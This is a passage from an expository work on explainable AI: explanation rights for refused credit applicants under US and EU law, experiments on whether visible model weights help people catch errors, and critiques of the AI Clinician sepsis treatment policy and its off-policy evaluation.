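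In April 2026 the CFPB changed what a refused applicant can do with the reasons she is given, by removing the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a rule that looked neutral could count as discrimination if it disadvantaged a protected group more than others. Such a rule now counts only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage a group, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The article does not list any change to the duty to give reasons among the core changes.

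The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 while advocacy groups were challenging it in court. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that lenders who followed the rule in good faith during the challenge may escape liability for doing so, even if a judge later strikes it down. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed another lawsuit on 29 October.

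### Explanations under European law

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, contained no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. The EU Court of Justice took a broader view in February 2025, in a case involving the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides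 how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have serious adverse effects and rely on systems the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that summer an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same classification, so a refused applicant may be unable to use the right before December 2027.

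### Correcting a file and correcting a rule

Explaining a bad rule correctly does not change the rule. Suppose a model gives tenants lower scores because past loans to tenants carried harsh terms that led many to default. A refusal letter that gives "rents home" as the reason is accurate, but the applicant must still buy a home or go without the loan, and the model will keep giving other tenants lower scores.

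Defenders of explanations reply that knowing the reasons for a decision lets people correct wrong data and contest the decision. The case for correcting data is strong. A letter that cites missed payments would lead the applicant to check them, and correcting one clerical mistake would be enough to get her the loan. But the correction helps only her unless the lender looks for the same mistake in other files.

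Contesting the rule itself is harder, but explanations sometimes give people grounds to do so. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance test scores and race. The counterfactuals for black students included a change of race to white, which was direct evidence that being black lowered their predicted grades. The counterfactuals for white students changed only the test score, but race could still have affected their predictions, because a counterfactual shows only some of the features a decision depends on.

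Ustun and colleagues printed a set of changes for a 28-year-old borrower that contains a similar clue. One of the changes is to go from no payments 60 to 89 days late to one. The software considers only changes that raise the score, so the model must have counted a seriously late payment in the borrower's favor. Overlapping columns for late payments may be the cause, as with the lender's columns for income and salary deposits. Any borrower who saw this change would know that something was wrong. But an American notice could list "late payments" as a reason without mentioning that having one raised the score, and the reason would look sensible.

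Many faults do not show up in any single explanation. The tenant can't tell from her letter whether the model is too harsh on tenants or whether tenants really do default more. She would need other people's repayment records. Wachter and colleagues expect large statistical analyses to uncover systematic bias better than individual explanations do. Even if she had the statistics, her federal claim would be weaker now that the effects test has ended. The Federal Reserve has nevertheless warned that rental and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

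The search for counterfactuals can do more when the lender runs it on everyone before launch. Ustun and colleagues used it this way to find that the feature for past defaults left some applicants with no route to approval, which no refused applicant could have discovered from her own letter. Replacing that feature would reopen a route for everyone it had shut out.

### How often people act on their reasons

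The value of reasons to applicants depends on how many use them. In 2019 Barocas and colleagues called for research on what people do with such explanations, and the studies since then offer only indirect evidence. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites work by the psychologist Ruth Byrne, who argues that people affected by decisions often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome. That preference doesn't establish that people follow the advice or that it works.

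Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, explained an Austrian score for job-seekers to 30 people, including some it might have affected. Afterwards they could discuss whether the score was fair, though the detail and quality of their arguments varied with how well they had understood it. The job-seeker in the explanation was fictional and the employment agency never put the score into regular use, so nobody had a decision to appeal. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, catalogued 60 actions that people might take in response to an AI system, such as phoning a pharmacist or asking a colleague. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers, who would operate such systems and can take actions that a refused applicant can't.

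None of these studies followed refused applicants to count how many disputed an entry, how many won, or how many later got a loan and repaid it. Lenders already have much of this information in their files on people who applied again. Barocas and colleagues suggest using such histories to find out which changes worked for earlier applicants in similar circumstances. Lenders could also use the files to check whether people who followed the advice repaid their loans.

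## Whether people catch a model's mistakes when they can see inside it

Unlike a refused applicant, who reads the reasons after the lender has decided, operators such as loan officers and doctors see a model's output before they act on it, so they have a chance to stop a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) expected that people would do this better if they could see how the model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports their four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay.

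### One model displayed in four ways

The researchers fitted linear regressions to the prices of apartments sold on New York's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015. One model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. According to an earlier draft of the paper, it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other model kept those weights and used six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway.

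Everyone in the experiments saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Four groups also had a model that predicted the price, and these groups differed only in whether the model used two features or eight and whether they could see its weights. A fifth group had no model. For nearly all the apartments, the two-feature and eight-feature models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000.

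In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised pricing ten apartments, learning the real price each time, and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own price. The table shows the average gaps for the ten apartments with ordinary layouts.

| Display | Guess of the model's prediction, against the prediction | Own price, against the model's prediction | Own price, against the sale price |
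|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw two weights were much better than the others at guessing the model's output, while those who saw eight were the worst.

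People who saw the two-feature model understood it better, but they followed its predictions only about as closely as people who saw eight features and no weights. On ordinary apartments, every group would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price.

The last two apartments had odd layouts. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced the invented apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, although few buyers would pay that much for two extra bathrooms in such a small home.

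On average, people in the four groups with a model priced the invented apartment at between $1.25 million and $1.48 million, depending on the group. People who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. On the real two-bathroom apartment, showing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price, but those who saw them gave prices further from the sale price.

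People without a model priced the two-bathroom apartment reasonably well, and better than people who saw a model's wrong price. Ignorance of apartments therefore doesn't explain why participants failed to correct the model.

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. The same participants relied too little on the model for ordinary apartments and too much for unusual ones, so a display that raised or lowered trust overall would have fixed one problem and worsened the other.

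The second experiment divided the prices by ten, in case New York's high prices had confused people from elsewhere. The main results were the same with 750 new participants.

### Why the visible weights made people worse at correcting errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Each person's guess of the model's output stayed on the screen while they set their own price. People who could see the model's two weights could guess its inflated price for an odd apartment well, so they had a high number in front of them. People who couldn't see the weights guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. The second was that the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the layout.

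In the third experiment, the 1,000 participants instead priced all twelve apartments before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and revised their prices. This time, the people who saw the weights were as good as everyone else at correcting the model's errors.

This experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

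Weight of advice measures how far people move from their own estimate towards a model's prediction. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway, so their weight of advice is 0.5. The measure did not differ significantly between the simplest display, a two-feature model with visible weights, and the most opaque, an eight-feature model with hidden weights. It also did not change when the researchers labelled the hidden model a "human expert".

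In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model without having to guess its output, which removed the anchor. Half of them saw a message beside each odd apartment saying that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account. The table gives people's average price estimates for two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced both, so a lower estimate means people corrected it more.

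| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights shown, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Weights hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Weights shown, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Weights hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw its weights, so the anchor can't have been the only cause. With a warning, the remaining differences between people who saw the weights and people who didn't were not statistically significant.

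The researchers concluded that the weights had probably overloaded people with information. The effect of the warning fits that explanation, but a display with only two weights doesn't contain much information. Perhaps seeing how the weights added up to the price made it look justified. In the first experiment, people who saw two weights were slightly more confident in the model than those who saw eight features and no weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The second experiment found no significant difference. The researchers didn't record what people looked at or ask them to think aloud, so it's unclear from the data whether the weights distracted people or persuaded them.

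In a small pilot study for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-feature model's weights began to give initial prices for new apartments that were close to the model's predictions, before they saw those predictions. They had probably learned the weights and started to apply them. This helps when the model is right, but it can make it hard for people to notice when the model is wrong, because they are using the same rule.

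The researchers themselves saw from the same weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they invented apartments that would expose this. They were looking for a fault in the whole model, with plenty of time, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. The Pittsburgh team, which found the asthma rule in its pneumonia model, was also examining a model before anyone used it. The experiments are therefore evidence against showing weights to operators by default, but not against developers reading them.

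### Data scientists looking for planted faults

However, developers do not always find faults when they read a model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had a GAM with its curves, from the InterpretML package, and the other five had boosted trees with SHAP plots. The data came from the 1994 American census, and the researchers had altered some columns to imitate problems that data scientists had described in earlier interviews.

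| Problem | How the participants met it | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | Age replaced by 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal staff split among three names for the same kind of job | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns recording the same education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands | Weekly hours grouped into 0–30, 30–60 and so on | 3 of 11 |
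| Old data | A question about whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A question about how to improve the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

The first four problems were in the data, and participants found them in 11 out of 44 chances. The marking was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. The researchers' questions also showed participants where to look. For the missing ages, they asked about the relationship between age and income, and the plot showed a spike at 38.

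One participant noticed the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. Another compared average ages in the data, found the same pattern as in the SHAP plot, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But both the plot and the averages came from the altered data, so comparing them could not reveal the alteration.

The participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and free for anyone to use, and assumed the numbers on the plots must make sense. People missed faults while using the displays, but Kaur and colleagues had no comparison group working without a tool, so the study can't show whether the displays made people miss more.

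Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the ordinary displays, and the rest saw versions in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the features so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. People who saw the rearranged displays had less confidence in the model, especially if they were using the GAM. The GAM's users also answered factual questions about the plots more accurately than SHAP's users and found the task less demanding. This is some support for interpretable models over post hoc explanations, although people who read a plot correctly may still fail to recognize a fault.

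The doubts had little effect on whether people thought the model was ready for use. About two-thirds rated it ready, and the rearranged displays did not significantly lower these ratings or lead more people to voice suspicions about the data. One person who saw a rearranged SHAP display made up a story about a married, college-educated man to show that the results were reasonable. But another, using a rearranged GAM, asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

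### When seeing inside a model helps

Other studies have found that explanations can mislead people. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite an experiment in which adding feature attributions to a model's predictions did not improve people's decisions and led them to accept wrong predictions. They also cite studies in which such explanations raised people's confidence without improving their understanding. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach cite research in which explanations did harm when the system was uncertain.

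Researchers often don't measure whether people catch errors. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, summarizes an earlier review which found that questionnaires in past studies asked mainly about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. A display could score well on all of these and still make people worse at spotting mistakes. In the apartment experiments, the display with two visible weights would have scored higher on a questionnaire about confidence, at least in the first experiment.

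Seeing inside a model does help with some tasks. When people could see the two-feature model's weights, their error in guessing its output was more than a third lower than when the weights were hidden. This would help field workers who have to apply a rule without a computer. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach also report research showing that different kinds of explanation may be better at exposing different kinds of unfairness. A person checking for a particular kind of unfairness already knows roughly what to look for, unlike someone pricing apartments who has no reason to check the number of bathrooms.

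Knowing the subject also helps people catch mistakes. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' first study knew about machine learning but were mostly unfamiliar with the census data. The Pittsburgh team had doctors to interpret the asthma rule. The team also had a strong reason to doubt the model, because they were deciding whether to use it on patients. The participants in the two experiments had little to lose. Those pricing apartments were paid between $1.00 and $2.50 regardless of accuracy, and the data scientists got $20 in lunch coupons or gift cards.

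### Warnings, first judgements and prototypes

The warning is the best-tested remedy in these experiments. It lowered the average price for the larger invented apartment by $160,000 among people who saw the weights and by $50,000 among those who didn't. The average was still $50,000 higher among people who saw neither the weights nor a warning than among people who saw both, so drawing attention to the odd layout mattered more than whether people saw the weights.

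But the researchers knew which apartments were odd because they had made them that way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases in practice, but they did not test this. Such a detector might have flagged the pneumonia patients whose heart rates fell in a range missing from the training data. It would not have flagged patients with asthma, because the hospitals' records contained many of them. It also would not have flagged the patients whose needs the American care-management score underestimated. A design fault that affects a common kind of case needs some other remedy. The participants also saw only two warnings, whereas an operator who sees one every few minutes may stop reading them.

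The apartment experiments also tried asking people for their own judgement first. When people had already committed to a price, seeing the weights did no measurable harm. But every group in the third experiment made a first judgement, and the experiment dropped the guess about the model's output, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from asking first. Asking first adds work, because an operator has to assess every case twice. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar interventions, designed to interrupt quick intuitive judgements, reduced overreliance.

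A third proposal is to hide the weights until someone asks for them, so that a doctor who doubts a prediction can check them without everyone having to see them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend testing this. Most explanation displays still don't offer such choices, according to earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarize.

Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend a different kind of explanation, the prototype, which is a typical example of a class. A lender's software could show a loan officer a past borrower who resembles the applicant and who defaulted. Because a full record may have hundreds of columns, they prefer prototypical parts, which are small groups of related features that often occur together, such as low income with several recent missed payments. They draw on the idea from psychology that people tend to judge things by comparing them with a typical case. So an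 officer might notice at once that an applicant doesn't fit, and then study the details.

This could work well for the apartment with three bathrooms, because the software would find no similar sold apartment, and the missing match would be a warning. But prototypes come from the training data, so they share its faults. For a pneumonia patient with asthma, the closest prototype might be another asthmatic who survived, and the comparison would make the model's mistake more convincing.

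The evidence for prototypes is also thin for tabular data. Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that nobody has yet successfully built prototypical parts for tabular models. They cite one study in which prototypical parts made classifiers easier to interpret, and another, covering images, text, audio and other kinds of data, in which people preferred and better understood explanations by example. But preferring an explanation is different from using it to catch an error, as the apartment experiments showed for visible weights.

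### From paid participants to professionals

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that their results cover one kind of model, one task and people without special training. An estate agent would probably find three bathrooms in 726 square feet more striking than the participants did, and would lose money by overpricing the apartment. A doctor who receives unsafe advice about treating sepsis knows still more and has far more reason to be careful. Professionals also have time to learn how a model behaves, while the participants used theirs for one short session.

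Other differences might make professionals do worse. The participants practised on apartments and then learned the real prices, but a caseworker may never find out whether an application she passed was fraudulent. She also has a queue of other cases, and she may need to justify overruling the model. Technical training alone may not be enough to catch a model's mistakes, since the participants in the Kaur study built models for a living and still missed most of the planted faults.

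Evidence from professionals at work is more informative than either experiment. The doctors who chose patients for the American care-management programme, for example, did little to correct the score's bias. They couldn't see the model's weights, so we can't tell from their decisions whether seeing them would have helped, but the case suggests that expertise and real stakes are not enough to make people correct a model.

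The apartment results are most useful in other settings as a warning about method. The most surprising finding contradicted the researchers' intuition, and they discovered it only by testing people on cases that the researchers knew the model got wrong. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach argue that anyone who claims a system is intelligible should state who needs to do what with it, and then test whether those people can. A hospital could do this before it adopts a risk score by giving its own doctors past cases, including some the model gets badly wrong, and hiding the model's weights from half of the doctors.

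## A learned policy for treating sepsis

The AI Clinician, a policy that researchers at Imperial College London and several American institutions published in 2018, recommends drug doses for intensive care patients with sepsis. A sepsis alert like Epic's only warns staff that a patient may be ill. Unlike the people in the apartment experiments, who had no special training and judged each home once, intensive care doctors are experts who reconsider the doses every few hours, after seeing how the patient responded.

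Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that organs fail. Doctors usually give fluid through a vein and, if the pressure stays low, add a vasopressor, a drug that raises it by narrowing the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the traditional target is a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, and more than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Too much fluid can cause respiratory failure, and high doses of vasopressors can harm the heart. The researchers trained their model on whether patients survived, because doctors disagree about the right balance and there were no agreed correct answers to train it on.

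### From hospital records to a table of doses

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables such as blood pressure, laboratory results and age. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups, so that steps in the same group had similar readings. Each group is a state, and a patient moves from state to state as the illness develops.

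The researchers also simplified the treatments by dividing the doses of each drug into five levels, one for no drug and four for increasing amounts, which gave 25 combinations. For each state and combination, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states in the next four hours, leaving out moves seen fewer than five times. A patient's course ended with a reward of +100 for survival or −100 for death. No earlier step earned a reward, so the policy got no credit for restoring a patient's blood pressure unless the patient lived.

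The computer then estimated the value of each combination a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

Here T is the share of patients who moved to state s′, R is the reward on arrival (zero until the end), and V is the value of the best combination in s′. The factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose 70 per cent of patients given a high dose move to a state with a value of 60, and the other 30 per cent to a state with a value of −20. The high dose has a value of 0.99 × (0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20), or about 36. If patients given a low dose split evenly between the same two states, the low dose has a value of about 20, so the policy recommends the high one. Changing the recommendation in one state alters the values of the states that lead to it, so the computer repeats the calculation until the recommendations stop changing.

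The result is a table of 750 states with one recommended combination for each. Anyone can look up a row, so the policy is readable in a narrow sense. But each state is an unnamed cluster defined by dozens of measurements, so a doctor can't easily tell what the patients in state 517 have in common.

The researchers applied the policy to 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals and estimated its value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' decisions, on a scale from −100 to 100. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients had been on vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30 per cent. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

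### Estimating results from other people's decisions

No patient in these records received treatment because the AI Clinician recommended it. Its score of 84.5 comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's results from data produced by other people's decisions. The usual method, importance sampling, counts patients more heavily if their treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. A patient's weight is

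w = Π [π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)]

The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient received at step t, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would choose it. The symbol Π means multiplying the fractions for all the steps together.

If the new policy always recommends a single dose in each state, the top of the fraction is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise, so one mismatch removes the patient from the estimate. If each patient needs ten decisions, and doctors independently agree with the policy on each one 60 per cent of the time, all ten will match for only about 0.6 per cent of patients (0.6¹⁰). In a hospital with 1,000 patients, the estimate would rest on about six.

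Those few patients may also have very unequal weights. Suppose ten patients match the policy at each of three decisions. For nine of them, doctors chose the matching dose half the time at every step, so each has a weight of 1/0.5³ = 8. For the tenth, doctors chose the first two doses half the time but the last only 5 per cent of the time, so her weight is 1/(0.5² × 0.05) = 80. Six of the nine survive. If the tenth patient also survives, the estimated survival rate is 84 per cent, and if she dies it is 32 per cent.

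Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this problem on data from the same Boston hospital. Several of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper. The team trained a separate sepsis policy with the same 750 states and 25 dose combinations, so the figures do not describe the AI Clinician itself. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose, the evaluation could use only 167 patients.

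One estimation method ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. The only patients whose treatment matches that policy throughout are those who never needed fluid or vasopressors, and they seldom die. Another method calculates results from the learned transitions between states, without weighting patients. It gave the researchers' policy a value of about 70, even though a value of 50 would mean that nobody died.

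To address the matching problem, the AI Clinician's developers softened their policy for the evaluation. They assumed that it would choose its recommended combination 99 per cent of the time and any of the others the remaining 1 per cent. This keeps every patient in the estimate, but if the other 24 combinations share the 1 per cent equally, a single mismatch makes a patient count about 2,400 times less, all else being equal.

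The low death rate among patients who got the recommended doses is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between recommended and actual doses for their own policy, and found the same pattern, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. The curves were similar for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, so when a policy recommends low doses, the patients who got far more than it recommended tend to be those most likely to die.

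### Strange doses in particular states

Gottesman and colleagues examined individual recommendations and found faults that were not visible in the overall scores. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Almost all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Hardly any had gone untreated, so the data contained little evidence against withholding treatment.

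*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) points out that states that mix different kinds of patient can cause a similar fault. Suppose a state contains 80 mildly ill patients who get no vasopressor and 20 severely ill patients who all get one. Eight patients in each group die, but 12 of the severely ill would have died without the drug. The death rate is 10 per cent without vasopressors and 40 per cent with them, so the program recommends none for anyone in that state. If a hospital followed this advice, four more patients would die. The asthma rule in the pneumonia model arose in the same way.

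The choice of available actions can also produce strange recommendations. When Gottesman and colleagues let a policy decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, it recommended the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. The policy had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once it could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

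Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the AI Clinician to look for faults in it, and reported the results in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used 5,366 patients from the Boston data who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided the treatment into one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. They plotted one patient's blood pressure, the doctors' doses and the policy's recommendations hour by hour. For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, the patient's blood pressure was below 65 mmHg and the policy recommended no treatment.

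Jeter and colleagues think the original four-hour steps could cause the opposite mistake. A patient's blood pressure may collapse, then recover within the same step because a doctor gives a vasopressor, which works almost at once. The record for that step could then show normal pressure with a vasopressor, and a policy trained on many such records might recommend the drug for patients who don't need it.

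They also objected to the developers' claim that the policy was clinically interpretable. The developers had trained a second model, a random forest, to predict when the policy would give each drug, and ranked the variables by their importance to that prediction. The ranking contained sensible clinical measurements. But it is a global explanation, and Jeter and colleagues argue that it doesn't show why the policy recommends a particular dose for a particular patient. Like Rotterdam's ranking of features, it also doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the prediction, so it would look equally sensible for a policy that withheld vasopressors whenever blood pressure fell.

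### The developers' reply

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They called their system a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They argued that Jeter and colleagues had trained a different model on a small part of the data, so its strange advice was not evidence against the original. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had shown only one patient, an unusual one whose own doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors.

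The objection to the single case is fair, because the published AI Clinician may never have recommended leaving such a patient untreated, and nobody can estimate from one plot how often any policy does so. But Gottesman and colleagues reported that the policies they trained tended to under-treat the sickest patients, and three years later Liu and colleagues found a bias against aggressive treatment in another version of the method.

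Jeter and colleagues had also pointed out that, in the developers' own figures, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' decisions. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this score counts only the healthiest patients, those who received no drugs, and that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. The higher doses rule out a general tendency to recommend no treatment, but they don't establish that the patients who count most toward the AI Clinician's score resemble the rest.

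Two of the developers' other checks gave limited reassurance. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the policy's recommended combination in more than 5 per cent of the decisions in the training data, so most of its advice matched treatment that doctors already gave at least occasionally. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, they had chosen it in 5 per cent of decisions or less. The developers also simulated 2.5 million patient courses from the learned movements between states and got a death rate of 22.47 per cent, almost exactly the real 22.5. The simulated treatments followed doctors' usual decisions, so this result shows that the model can reproduce what happened under existing care, but not whether it can predict what would happen under a new policy.

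Komorowski and colleagues agreed that their importance ranking doesn't explain decisions for individual patients. They also defended giving no reward for good blood pressure, because trials have found that treatments can improve such short-term measures without saving lives.

### What a doctor can judge from a recommendation

A doctor needs no mathematics to recognise a strange action in a familiar situation, such as giving no treatment to a patient whose blood pressure has been dangerously low for hours. A table of the policy's recommendations lets doctors check for such actions before any patient is at risk. Gottesman and colleagues recommend that clinical experts check the policy at every stage, including whether the states describe meaningful groups of patients.

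It is much harder to judge whether the estimated values are right. The policy is useful only if it sometimes departs from what doctors do, so an unusual dose could be a fault or an improvement. If it recommends slightly less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctor would, a reader can't tell from the row in the table or the values behind it which choice is right. The values may be wrong because the records leave out something doctors noticed at the bedside, and inspecting the table and values won't reveal what is missing.

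The table can also change greatly when the clustering program is run again, so a panel of doctors who approved every row of one version might learn little about the next. In a simpler experiment with 100 states, Gottesman and colleagues reran the program from different random starting points, using the same data and learning method. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices, and with 200 states agreement fell to 14 per cent.

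### Later policies with safety limits

The AI Clinician's team has since worked with safety researchers to try to prevent the strange actions. They defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment, based on expert opinion and earlier research, and drew up unsafe scenarios to limit what the policy could recommend. Such limits can remove a danger that doctors already recognise, but they can't help in choosing among the remaining doses.

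Liu and colleagues replaced the single recommendation with a range. Their program recalculates the value of each dose on many random resamples of the data, then marks the dose as acceptable, significantly worse than the best, or never seen in that state. The last label is especially useful to a doctor because it identifies advice that no data support. The researchers also grouped patients in septic shock separately, which reduced the bias against treatment.

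There is still reason to be cautious about their results. With survival as the only reward, the program rejected 69.9 per cent of the doctors' decisions with 99 per cent confidence. It also found no significant difference in value between the doctors' decisions and a policy of no vasopressors and minimal fluid. Either these treatments achieve very little in intensive care, or the program's estimates still mix the effects of treatment with the effects of illness. Resampling can't detect this error because it is present in every resample.

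In *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) built a successor to the AI Clinician that takes a patient's whole history into account and stays closer to what doctors do. To compare the two, they asked three intensive care consultants to prescribe for ten past patients and state their uncertainty. The table gives the share of doses that fell outside the limits of all three consultants.

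| Source of the dose | Fluids | Vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who treated the patient | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| AI Clinician | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Successor policy | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The figures are consistent with a total of 30 judged decisions, in which case the AI Clinician's 23.3 per cent would be seven doses. Li and colleagues call the study a small pilot. It suggests that the AI Clinician's vasopressor advice often looked wrong to experts, but a policy can score highest in this comparison by agreeing with doctors, whether or not their patients do well.

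### Intensive care doctors and explained advice

Three groups of experiments tested what doctors do with such advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud as they made treatment decisions on real patient cases, using an interface that showed the AI Clinician's recommendations, some with explanations. The explanations made the clinicians more confident in their decisions and made the system seem more useful to them, but did not seem to affect how often they followed its advice.

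The researchers found four patterns of behaviour. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, while others relied on some part of it in every decision. A third group considered each recommendation and accepted or overrode it as a whole. The rest negotiated, for example by following one part of a recommendation and adjusting or delaying another.

Negotiation may well be sensible oversight, but it creates a problem for the policy's value estimates, which assume that the policy also chooses every later dose. If a doctor accepts the reduced fluid but refuses the extra vasopressor meant to go with it, the patient gets a treatment that neither the doctor nor the policy would have chosen alone. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that this partial reliance could change the effect of treatment in unknown ways.

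A larger experiment isolated the effect of explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to each prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients from a set of 24. Every doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had prescribed, some with the AI Clinician's doses, and some with those doses plus a feature-importance explanation. The table shows how much prescriptions differed, in either direction, from those written for the same patients without advice.

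| What the doctor saw | Fluid, ml per hour | Vasopressor, mcg per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI advice with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant when doctors saw AI advice, with or without an explanation, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. Doctors rated the explanations at only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained advice more closely. Several said the variables in the explanations did not seem physiologically plausible. Noticing this could in principle help a doctor discover a fault in a policy, but on average, adding an explanation made no substantial difference to how far doctors shifted their doses.

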